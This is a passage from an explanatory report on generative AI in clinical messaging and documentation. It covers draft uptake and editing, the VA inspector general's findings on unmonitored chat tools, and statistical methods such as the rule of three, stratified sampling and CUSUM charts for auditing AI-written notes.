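In practice, clinicians don't use most AI-drafted replies. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) used audit logs, which store what each user does in the record system, to study 75 healthcare professionals at a large health system in New York City from October 2023 to August 2024. When the software showed a draft, the professionals chose to start from it 19.4% of the time. Usage rose from 12% to 20% as the team improved the model's instructions.

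The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports a median response time of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without one. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so they may have responded faster with drafts because they used them for easier messages.

The saving is small even at face value. About 20 of every 100 messages get a reply. If the 19.4% applies to those replies, as seems likely, about four of them start from a draft, which saves roughly a minute and a half in total. Glancing at each of the other 96 drafts for one second would use up that time.

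Other early pilots had similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 23 studies. In the live systems, clinicians typically used between 12% and 20% of drafts, although one pilot reached 35.8% after adding nurses. In that pilot, only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. In a randomised pilot, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading messages, took no less time to reply and wrote longer replies.

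These pilots used now outdated models, and better drafts have probably raised usage since. Low usage had one safety benefit, because an error is less likely to reach the patient if the clinician ignores the draft. The MedStar physicians, by contrast, started with a draft every time.

### How much editing a draft needs

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warns that a clinician who corrects everything in an AI draft may do more work than one who writes the reply alone. It bases this on 146,000 conversations between primary care patients and clinicians at a rural health system. That number is a little misleading, because *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) used about 144,000 of the conversations as training data and tested the models on 700 messages, of which 100 were partly synthetic. No clinician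 sent any of the drafts to a patient, and the researchers did not time any editing.

The researchers compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message. A small language model trained for this purpose searched the draft for content matching each sentence of the clinician's reply. This gives recall, the percentage of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains, and precision, the percentage of the draft that the clinician would keep.

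The best result, 43% recall and 20% precision, came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions describing the kinds of content that good replies contain. If we treat content as words and the clinician wants to send 100, the draft would contain 43 of them within a text of about 215 words. The clinician would have to delete 172 words and write another 57.

The researchers take the harmonic mean of the two percentages, 26%, and interpret it as a 26% reduction in editing. That seems too generous. If deleting a word took as much effort as writing one, the clinician would do 229 words' worth of work instead of 100. Deleting is much faster than writing, so the draft could still save time, but only if the clinician can quickly see which 172 words to remove.

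Tim Burdick, a family physician and one of the researchers, told Dartmouth that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that the benefit becomes substantial only when physicians edit less than 30% of a draft. Based on the precision figure, they would delete 80% of even the best model's text.

Some of that deleted text is correct. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it scored 24%, about the same as the best model. Doctors answer the same message in very different ways, so a hospital that logs heavy editing may be measuring personal preference as much as error.

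The difference in the drafts' content is more worrying. The table shows the share of replies containing each kind of content, averaged over three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers.

| Content | Clinicians' replies | Drafts with basic instructions | Drafts with instructions describing good replies | Drafts after training on past replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 26% | 2% |
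| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 13% | 2% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 94% | 23% |
| Treatment or test plan | 19% | 82% | 79% | 26% |

With basic instructions, the models almost always gave an assessment and hardly ever asked a question. Dartmouth describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require a change in diet, while a physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Every sentence in the draft could have been medically reasonable, and a busy reviewer could easily have approved it.

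### The argument against relying on vigilance

In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argued that healthcare relies too much on human oversight to make AI safe, because people are unreliable at staying vigilant. The later experiments support this argument and suggest that the problem could grow as models improve, because clinicians will use more of the drafts and have less reason to doubt them.

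A more accurate model can let more errors reach patients if clinicians use more of its drafts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of drafts contain a serious error, and that clinicians use 20% of drafts and catch a third of the errors in them. Of 10,000 drafts, 200 contain an error, clinicians use 40 of those, and about 27 errors reach patients. If a better model halves the error rate to 1% but clinicians then use 60% of drafts, they use 60 of the 100 faulty ones. If they still catch a third of the errors, 40 reach patients.

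Each draft is safer than before, but patients receive more errors from drafts. The calculation is probably too pessimistic in assuming that clinicians are as likely to use a faulty draft as a sound one, and probably too optimistic in assuming that they stay equally alert as errors become rarer. It also leaves out the mistakes clinicians would have made writing replies themselves, so total errors might still fall.

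Asking clinicians to be more careful is not much of a solution, because care takes time. Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, says that AI assistance can place an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians (summarised in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, 2025). An article in BMJ Future Health (2026) makes a similar point about clinicians already working at the limits of their time and attention. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports a legal version of the same objection.

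Reviewers might also lose some of the skill that review depends on. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to point out polyps on the video. In procedures done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards.

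The colonoscopy study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the decline. It also examined a single-task tool and a visual skill, so its results don't show whether physicians who edit drafts for years become worse at working out what a patient has left out of a message.

### Making review work better

A reviewer who catches a third of serious errors still prevents some harm, so the case against relying on vigilance is more a reason to support clinicians and add other checks than to stop reading drafts. Adler-Milstein and colleagues themselves suggest ways to design AI tools to improve human attention. Biro and Ratwani propose highlighting critical parts of a draft, such as medication names. Highlighting might have helped with the misspelt drug in their experiment, but it would not have helped with the ketoacidosis, because the draft didn't mention that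 diagnosis.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) provides randomised evidence for a more ambitious warning. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training were given six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating for each case, shown as a percentage and a red, amber or green light. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families.

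The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher. In the group's earlier trial, flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points, so the warnings may recover about half of the loss. The two trials used different models, however, and cannot be compared exactly. The result is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Since the physicians saw both kinds of warning together, it is unclear which one helped. A green light on a wrong answer could presumably make matters worse, so a hospital would need to know how often the three models miss an error.

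The way a model explains its answer can also affect clinicians' accuracy. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which radiologists saw a model's diagnosis with different kinds of explanation. As *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports, 101 radiologists each assessed 20 real cases. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow incorrect advice. A reasoned explanation gives clinicians something to check, but someone with 50 messages to answer is less likely to accept the extra reading than a radiologist considering one scan.

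The evidence on training is less encouraging, and training alone looks insufficient. The physicians in the first Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training on the weaknesses of language models, far more than a hospital is likely to provide for a messaging tool, and the planted errors still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so they might have done even worse without the course.

Shorter drafts would give clinicians less to read, and in the New York study, professionals were more likely to use drafts that were short, readable and informative. But shortening a draft can also remove useful content. When Seegmiller and colleagues trained the three small models on clinicians' past replies, precision on one set of 300 real messages rose from 7% to 15%, while recall fell from 26% to 16%. These figures imply that the drafts shrank from nearly four times the length of the clinician's reply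 to about the same length. Clinicians would have less to delete, but the drafts also left out more of what they wanted to say and still asked about symptoms only 2% of the time.

Further training on examples that rewarded the missing kinds of content raised that share to 29%, close to the clinicians' 36%. This deals with omissions better than relying on reviewers to spot them. Hospitals could also stop drafting replies to messages that need none, which would remove most of the clutter in the New York inboxes.

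For messages on which clinicians tend to disagree, Seegmiller and colleagues suggest that the software remind the clinician of something to consider, such as asking about symptoms, instead of writing the reply. The physician answering the woman with nausea would then start with a question to think about rather than a plausible paragraph about her diet to approve. The researchers leave testing this idea to future work.

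## Chat tools in US veterans' hospitals

The physicians in the MedStar experiment knew that an AI had drafted the replies they saw, but someone reading a patient's record may not know that an AI wrote part of it, because a colleague can paste AI-written text into a note without marking it. In hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), nobody can tell afterwards which records an AI helped to write.

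The department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), an independent watchdog, found this when it examined two general-purpose chat tools between October 2025 and February 2026. VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave an early warning in January, and VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) gave the full findings in June. The inspectors read policies, internal documents and meeting minutes, and interviewed leaders. Their evidence is about whether VA would notice if the tools caused harm, and they report no error rate for the tools and no harmed patient.

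### How the tools entered clinical use

VA lets its staff use two chat tools with patient information: VA GPT, which it built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The clinician pastes in text from the record and types a prompt. The model writes an answer based on that text, and the clinician can copy the answer into the record. This is open chat, as in ChatEHR, except that the clinician moves the text in and out by hand.

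One of VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that the tools "are not purpose-built as clinical solutions". VA still helped staff use them clinically, with tip sheets, regular online presentations and instructions for writing clinical notes with VA GPT. Two employees built an app where colleagues could share prompts, but VA did not centrally select or test the prompts.

The app was the inspectors' best source of information on what staff were doing. It contained 135 prompts, of which they judged 79 (59%) to be clinical. Of the clinical prompts, 56 were for drafting clinical notes, 17 for summarising a patient's care and six for something else.

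These are shares of prompts, not of use. Hundreds of clinicians might use one prompt every day while nobody uses the other 134. People who upload prompts are also probably more enthusiastic than the average user. The sample shows that staff were using the tools for clinical notes, but not how often.

VA OIG found no way to measure clinical use, and could only report activity on two discussion sites about AI as a sign of interest. Over 90 days, one site had 10,997 active users and the other had 4,835. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026), some outlets reported that more than 15,000 staff were using the chat tools, probably by adding these two numbers. Some people may have visited both sites, and reading about a chatbot doesn't mean someone used one on a patient's record. The larger site had 1,303 posts and replies and 1,933 reactions, so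 at least 70% of its active users neither posted nor reacted.

### Why VA classed only the note-writing tool as high-impact

In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, told federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. Under its memorandum, M-25-21, a use is high-impact if the AI is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect, among other things, people's health and safety. The memo's healthcare examples include diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. The memo merged two older categories, AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Agencies had 365 days to document that they were complying.

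VA was already piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts the note. VA placed the scribe in both of the older categories in 2024 and classed it as high-impact in 2025. It did not class VA GPT or Copilot Chat as high-impact, so the safeguards did not apply to them.

| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Typical clinical use | Drafting visit notes | Drafting notes and summaries |
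| Classed as high-impact | Yes | No |
| Testing before deployment | Required | Not required |
| Impact assessment | Required | Not required |
| Monitoring of performance and harm | Required | Not required |
| Training | Required, with assessment | General training and tips |
| Human oversight | Required | Left to each user |

A clinician who needs a note from a visit transcript can use the AI scribe, which VA has to test and monitor, or paste the transcript into VA GPT with a colleague's prompt. VA has not tested that prompt and will not find out how the note turned out. Using VA GPT this way arguably needs more testing than the scribe does, because the quality of the output depends on the prompt and every user can write a different one.

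VA probably classed the scribe as high-impact, but not the chat tools, because only the scribe has one obvious purpose. VA could argue instead that a chat tool is never the principal basis for a decision because a clinician reads the draft first, but clinicians also read the scribe's drafts. The memo's definition depends on how people use an AI system, so an agency has to check how its staff use a general-purpose model to know whether the definition applies.

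Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* reports that VA labeled 215 of the 367 AI uses in its 2025 inventory as high-impact. The inventory also had a category for uses that an agency presumes to be high-impact but decides are not, and VA put nothing in it. This suggests that VA never made a formal decision to exempt the clinical use of the chat tools from the high-impact label.

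### The officials' case and the inspectors' answer

The VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine and stressed each user's responsibility. A hospital trusts its doctors to judge their search results and doesn't test every search they make.

The inspectors called the analogy flawed because a search engine finds links to existing pages, while a chat tool produces new text, such as a visit note. A doctor who follows a link can see who wrote the page and when, but an invented sentence in a generated note looks the same as the true sentences around it. The comparison was also strange at the time because neither tool could search the web, so their medical knowledge was out of date. VA has since reported that Copilot Chat can search the web, which makes the analogy somewhat better for questions about medicine, but not for drafting notes from a chart.

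The leaders also said that they had put rapid access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This follows the part of M-25-21 that tells agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy that holds back innovation. The inspectors cited another part of the memo in response, which requires risk management proportionate to the expected risk.

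The leaders' position has some merit. VA's National AI Institute, one of the two teams coordinating AI in its hospitals, had three staff, who could not have reviewed every prompt. If VA had withheld the tools, some clinicians might have used consumer chatbots that it had not approved for patient information. A clinician who asks the tool for a note also has the chart open and can check the note better than an official in Washington could.

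But an individual clinician can't see patterns in the tool's errors. If VA GPT tends to misread doses written out in prose, twenty doctors might each correct the mistake in their own notes, or miss it, without anyone finding out that the fault is systematic. Duke found this kind of fault in its discharge summaries because a group of clinicians was testing a single task together.

After the January warning, a VA official told Nextgov/FCW that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions about care. VA was therefore relying on staff to review AI output before using it, and the MedStar experiment showed the weaknesses of that kind of review.

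The inspectors don't object to the chat tools themselves. They used Copilot Chat, with standardised and peer-reviewed prompts, to go through interview transcripts and documents for the review. They checked the output against the original material.

### No mention of AI in the incident reports

VA OIG searched VA's incident reporting system, Joint Patient Safety Reporting, for any mention of AI and found none. Hospital staff use the system to report errors and near misses, and safety specialists look for causes and patterns in the reports. VA shares the system with the military's Defense Health Agency, and it receives about 180,000 reports a year.

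This offers little reassurance, because such a search finds an AI error only if somebody notices it, reports it, knows that an AI was involved and writes that down. The form had no category for AI, so the last step depended on someone choosing to mention it.

If VA GPT left a penicillin allergy out of a note, another doctor who later relied on the note might prescribe amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and the patient could develop a severe rash. A nurse would report an allergic reaction to a drug but would have no reason to mention AI, because nothing in the note shows where the text came from. The AI lead at VA's National Center for Patient Safety described a similar problem to the inspectors, calling it "very tricky". A safety manager may file an incident by the patient's outcome and never identify the role of the AI.

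Suppose, as an invented example, that AI-written notes contribute to 1,000 harmful errors a year. On average, staff notice 300 of them, report 30, and recognise and mention AI's involvement in one. By chance alone, more than a third of years would then have no reports that mention AI. A search of the reports would therefore often give the same result as if there had been no errors.

The search provides some evidence that the tools didn't often fail in dramatic ways that staff blamed on AI, since somebody would probably have recorded such failures. It is of little use for detecting omissions and wrong details that a reader can't trace to a chatbot.

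Near misses are probably even harder to capture. A doctor who corrects a wrong dose in a draft is likely to think of this as editing, not as a safety incident to report. Yet hospitals could learn from these corrections how the tools fail before any patient is harmed.

Even with complete reporting, VA could not calculate an error rate, because it does not know how many notes the tools have written. Fifty reports would be alarming if clinicians had used the tools for 1,000 notes, but much less so if they had used them for a million. The trend in reports can also mislead, because the number of AI reports will almost certainly rise from zero once the form has a category for AI and staff know about it, even if the tools are getting safer.

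VA also can't make up for weak reporting by searching its records. If it discovered that a prompt had been leaving allergies out of notes for a month, it would have no list of the affected notes. Duke, by contrast, can look up every use of a saved prompt. A log linking each output to the record it ended up in would solve this, but it is hard to keep when clinicians copy the text by hand.

In 2025 the National Center for Patient Safety, which runs incident reporting, asked the Defense Health Agency to add AI to the list of causes on the incident reporting form, but no formal decision followed. The teams introducing the chat tools did not coordinate with the center. Its AI lead recalled only one meeting about AI with the office responsible for digital health.

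### The recommendations and VA's response

The January warning had some effect before the full review appeared. VA gave the patient safety centre a place on a committee that assesses AI. The centre planned to add an AI category to the next version of the reporting form, teach staff to recognise AI errors, and consider AI when investigating the causes of incidents.

In June, VA OIG recommended that VA decide which clinical uses of the chat tools to allow and who oversees them. It also recommended that VA assess whether the scribe's safeguards should apply to the chat tools, and that it include AI risks in its existing patient safety programmes. VA agreed to the first recommendation in principle and to the other two fully. It aims to complete all three by April 2027, 15 months after the warning.

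The inspectors had asked for an evaluation. VA went further on safeguards, saying it would write guidance to ensure testing, impact assessments and continuing monitoring of general-purpose tools in clinical use. It did not say that it would class the tools as high-impact, a classification that would make M-25-21's safeguards compulsory.

Testing the shared prompts would not take an especially large amount of staff time. If VA applied Duke's minimum of 30 evaluated runs to all 79 clinical prompts, reviewers would have to grade 2,370 outputs. At 10 minutes each, that is 395 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time work for one person. VA would need to repeat at least some of the tests whenever a tool changed, such as when Copilot Chat gained web search. The tests would not cover prompts that clinicians write for themselves, which may account for most use of the tools.

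The planned guidance will also include penalties for inappropriate use. These could discourage staff from reporting AI errors, since a report might reveal that they had used the tool in a way VA does not allow. The Joint Commission, which accredits VA's hospitals, and a partner organisation recommend voluntary, blinded reporting of AI incidents, which would reduce staff's fear of being penalised.

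Since June, VA has moved ahead with its medical AI scribe, which it does monitor. Robles (2026), in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*, reported in September that the department was seeking a contract to extend the scribe across its health system. If more clinicians get the scribe, some note drafting could move from open-ended chat to a tool with a fixed task.

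Some of the people behind the response have left. According to Bureaucracy Times, VA's chief technology and AI officer announced his departure in March, and the under secretary who signed the response resigned in July. The work can continue without these officials because the plan assigns it to committees, but monitoring also needs an identifiable person who acts on the results.

### How common is continuing oversight?

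VA is unusual in some respects. M-25-21 applies only to federal agencies, so private hospitals don't have to decide whether their chat tools are high-impact under it. VA's inspector general also publishes findings about it, while many hospitals with similar gaps would have no comparable public record.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) suggests that VA's problem is close to universal. According to the article, none of the 12 studies in a review of clinical AI deployments reported a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians, although nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing. The article concludes that human oversight ends as soon as the software goes live.

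That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The article does not name the review, so a reader can't check which deployments it covered or what counted as a formal mechanism. A hospital may have a mechanism that the study didn't report, particularly if the researchers were writing about the model's accuracy. With only 12, as many as a quarter of all deployments could have a mechanism, even if the 12 were a random sample and every study was complete. Yesil is also mainly concerned with gradual decline, the older worry about single-task software.

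Stanford's hospice screen and Duke's system-wide prompts are also clear counterexamples, but both come from university hospitals with their own data science teams, so they aren't evidence of what an average hospital does.

El Arab and colleagues concluded, more cautiously, that oversight after deployment is only partly specified and unevenly put into practice, rather than absent. This fits the VA well, where one tool had a full set of safeguards and two others used for similar work had none.

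*Clinical Domain* cites a finding that three-quarters of US health systems had deployed at least one AI application by 2026, up from 59% a year earlier, but the figure includes systems where nobody checks the output. According to the same source, hospitals more commonly rely on the supplier's accuracy figures than do their own validation and monitoring. It gives Cleveland Clinic as an example of a hospital system that did both. The clinic used a sepsis tool across more than 760,000 patient encounters and reported ten times fewer false alerts than with older tools. Unlike VA GPT, that tool performs a single task with a known outcome.

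## What a sample of outputs can show

A hospital that logs every AI output can ask experts to grade a few hundred and estimate how often the rest are wrong. The VA could not have audited the notes its chat tools helped write, because it had no list of those notes to sample from.

If two physicians find 4 bad patient summaries in a random sample of 100 from last month's 10,000, the estimated rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. True rates in this range fit the result reasonably well, so the full 10,000 could include anywhere from 160 to 980 bad summaries. Halving the width of the range would require grading about four times as many summaries.

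### When reviewers find no errors

The most dangerous kinds of error are usually rare, so reviewers will often find none. The true rate may still be well above zero. If a share p of all outputs contains a certain error, one randomly chosen output is free of it with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a completely clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

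(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if reviewers find no instance of an error in 300 outputs, the error could still affect up to 1% of outputs, at 95% confidence. The rule also gives the number of outputs reviewers must read to have a 95% chance of seeing an error of a given frequency at least once.

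| How often the error occurs | Reviews needed | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 outputs | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |

An error that affects 1 in every 10,000 summaries would occur about once a month at the hospital in the example. A full-time reviewer would need more than a year to have a good chance of seeing it once.

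At Stanford, an automated judge checked 719 of the roughly 7,100 ChatEHR summaries that clinicians generated over 12 weeks. If a kind of error never appeared in the sample, the upper limit on its rate is 3/719, or about 0.4%, so nearly 30 of the 7,100 summaries could have contained it. This assumes that the judge would have recognised the error and that the summaries were independent. Shah and colleagues sampled whole conversations, so some of the summaries probably drew on the same patient's record and could share the same mistake. The upper limit is therefore probably somewhat higher than 0.4%.

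The sample is much less informative about individual tasks. If the 2,387 sampled responses were spread evenly over Stanford's 849 task types, each type would have fewer than three. If a task has three sampled responses and all of them are sound, its error rate could still be as high as 63%. (This uses the exact equation, because the shortcut 3/n only works for larger samples.) To bring the limit down to 1% for every task, reviewers would need 300 clean responses for each, or about 255,000 in total, nearly 11 times as many as the chat produced in the period. In practice, common tasks make up most of a random sample, and many rare ones may not appear at all.

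The rule of three also accounts only for chance, not for errors in the sample that reviewers miss. In February 2024, Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, introduced AI Consult, a tool that comments on a clinician's notes during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an early safety audit in which Penda's own quality team reviewed 100 random cases. One had too little documentation to assess, and the team found no unsafe advice in the other 99, which puts the upper limit on the rate of unsafe advice at about 3%.

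In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), trained physicians then examined 1,469 uses of the same version from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). At that rate, the first audit would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding none in its 99 cases.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap. The two teams probably had different ideas of what counts as harmful, although the tool or its use may also have changed in between. The physicians classed only 37 of the 115 cases as major concerns (2.5% of all cases reviewed), and a later check found that many of those were judgement calls. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a mistaken treatment already in the clinician's notes. If Penda's team had counted only major concerns, its audit of 99 cases would have had about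 an 8% chance of finding none.

### Choosing which outputs to review

In a simple random sample, every output has the same chance of selection, so the error rate in the sample directly estimates the overall rate. In a stratified sample, the hospital divides the outputs into groups and then samples from each one. It can sample the groups in proportion to their size or take more from those where errors are more likely or more dangerous, which is called risk-weighted sampling.

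Suppose 1,000 of a month's 10,000 outputs mention a drug dose, and 10% of those contain an error, compared with 1% of the other 9,000. The true overall error rate is then 1.9%. Reviewers have time to check 300 outputs. The last two rows of the table give the standard error, which is roughly how far an estimate typically falls from the true rate.

| | Random | Stratified in proportion | Risk-weighted |
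|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs without doses reviewed | About 270 | 270 | 100 |
| Outputs with doses reviewed | About 30 | 30 | 200 |
| Errors found, on average | 6 | 6 | 21 |
| Standard error, overall rate | 0.79 points | 0.77 points | 0.92 points |
| Standard error, rate for outputs with doses | 5.5 points | 5.5 points | 2.1 points |

Risk-weighted sampling finds more than three times as many errors, which helps the hospital learn how the model fails. But the error rate in the sample is well above the true rate, so the hospital has to reweight the results. Each reviewed output without a dose represents 90 outputs (9,000/100), and each one with a dose represents 5 (1,000/200). If reviewers find 1 error in the first group and 20 in the second, the sample's error rate is 21 in 300, or 7%. The reweighted estimate is 1 × 90 + 20 × 5 = 190 errors in 10,000 outputs, or 1.9%.

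The large weights also make the overall estimate sensitive to a single error. If the reviewers happened to find two errors instead of one among the outputs without doses, the estimate would jump to 2.8%. Dropping that group from review would still be a mistake, because the hospital chose the groups based on the risks it already knew about.

Agweyu and colleagues stratified their Kenyan sample by age and kept the age groups in proportion. Few older people visit these clinics, so only 14 of 1,469 records came from patients aged 60 or over. None of the 14 contained harmful advice, and the published table gives a confidence interval of 0% to 0%. The rate in this group could be as high as 19%, by the exact version of the rule of three. A study of older patients would have to sample more of them and reweight.

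Reweighting only works if reviewers see some outputs from every group. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of 1,000 outputs from a later version of AI Consult, which shows a red alert when it detects a serious problem in the clinician's notes. All 1,000 outputs came with red alerts, and physicians judged 42 of them (4.2%) to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. No calculation can turn this into a rate for all the tool's output, because the sample leaves out every output without a red alert, including any where the tool overlooked a dangerous prescription and showed green.

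Leaving out the cases where a model is unsure has a similar effect. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) discusses an evaluation of an autonomous primary care system whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of cases. That figure covers only cases where the system's confidence passed a set threshold. In the others, the match rate was 87.0%, so disagreements were more than three times as common. If the filter hypothetically removed one case in five, the match rate for all cases would be 94.4%.

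### Detecting a change

A hospital that audits every month also wants to know whether the error rate has risen. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that current monitoring is too often manual, sporadic and reactive. They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

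One proposal is to treat monitoring as a hypothesis test. The hospital first decides how large a drop in performance it will tolerate, which is a clinical judgement, and then tests whether the actual drop is larger. The test should have a stated chance of raising a false alarm and a stated chance of missing a real decline.

A small sample can miss a large increase in errors. Suppose the share of bad summaries doubles from 4% to 8%, and the hospital grades 100 summaries before the change and 100 after it. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would detect the doubling only about a third of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, reviewers would have to grade about 430 summaries before the change and another 430 after it.

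Comparing two months ignores all the earlier ones, so a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total. Each month, the hospital adds the number of errors found in its 100 summaries and subtracts 6, which is halfway between the usual 4 and the 8 it wants to detect. If the total falls below zero, the hospital resets it to zero, and if it reaches 5, the hospital investigates. With 5, 7, 8 and 8 errors in successive months, the total would be 0, 1, 3 and then 5. The hospital would therefore investigate in the fourth month, although no single month's count is extreme.

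If the true rate stays at 4%, this chart gives a false alarm about once every 17 years on average. If the rate doubles, the alarm comes after about three months. By then the model has written about 2,400 bad summaries, 1,200 more than it would have at the old rate. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms.

False alarms become more common when a hospital monitors many tasks at once. With a 5% chance of a false alarm per test, testing 849 tasks each month would produce about 42 false alarms a month even if nothing had changed. The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each task would then need a p-value below 0.00006, meaning that a result at least as bad would occur less than 6 times in 100,000 if nothing had changed.

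That is not possible for most tasks. If a task has three sampled responses and the usual error rate is 4%, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.04³, or 0.000064, so even a task that failed every time would narrowly miss the threshold. This is a reason to pool related tasks and to let a person investigate three failures in a row, whatever the test result.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni's correction because it limits the expected share of alarms that are false, not the chance of having any false alarm. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold. With four tests, the thresholds are 1.25%, 2.5%, 3.75% and 5%. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones. Korom and colleagues used this procedure to compare four kinds of clinical error. Their largest p-value,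 for errors in ordering tests, was 3.4%. It met the 5% threshold but would have failed under Bonferroni's correction, which sets a threshold of 1.25% for all four tests.

An overall error rate can also hide a serious problem in a small group. If the error rate rises from 4% to 20% for the 5% of patients who need an interpreter, the overall rate rises only to 4.8%. Dolin and colleagues recommend checking whether errors are concentrated in particular groups, but they consider finding those groups an unsolved problem because it takes many graded cases, which are scarce.

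The paper covers only predictive models and explicitly excludes large language models. The performance test needs only graded outputs, so it should work for a fixed task such as a nursing handoff summary. The paper's other main proposal, testing whether the incoming data have changed, is less useful for open chat, because clinicians' requests change all the time and a change in what they ask is a weak sign that the answers have got worse.

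### Fifty doctors checking AI-written notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), shows how much work a thorough expert audit takes. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, a company with its own note-writing product. They used GPT-4, so the error rates are now mainly of historical interest.

The team ran 18 experiments with different instructions and workflows, each on 25 transcripts of mostly mock consultations, producing 450 notes. Two of the 50 doctors reviewed each note. They checked every sentence of the note against the transcript for hallucinations, then checked every sentence of the transcript for relevant information missing from the note. They classed an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

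| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.5%) | 1,712 (3.5%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of the errors) | 286 (17% of the errors) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm, because a larger share of hallucinations were major. That is true of an individual error, but the average note contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. Stanford's audit method would miss all of these omissions.

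The hallucination rate also depends heavily on the unit counted. The 191 hallucinated sentences are 1.5% of all sentences, but if each was in a different note, 42% of the notes contained one. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences in what researchers count probably explain part of that range.

The 1.5% is also an average over 18 set-ups, some much worse than others, so it is not the error rate of any one system. In one series of experiments, better instructions reduced major omissions from 61 to none in 25 notes. Even so, by the exact version of the rule of three, up to 11% of notes could still contain a major omission. The team also compared instructions on the same consultations, so the final version might do worse on new ones.

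The doctors received £5 per note, or £4,500 for 900 reviews, not counting the senior clinician's time. A hospital paying normal rates would spend far more per note. For each one, a doctor had to check about 29 sentences of the note and 110 of the transcript, and most of that reading was to find omissions. A patient's full record is usually much longer than the transcript of one consultation, so checking a chart summary the same way would take longer.

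### Physicians rating visits in Nairobi

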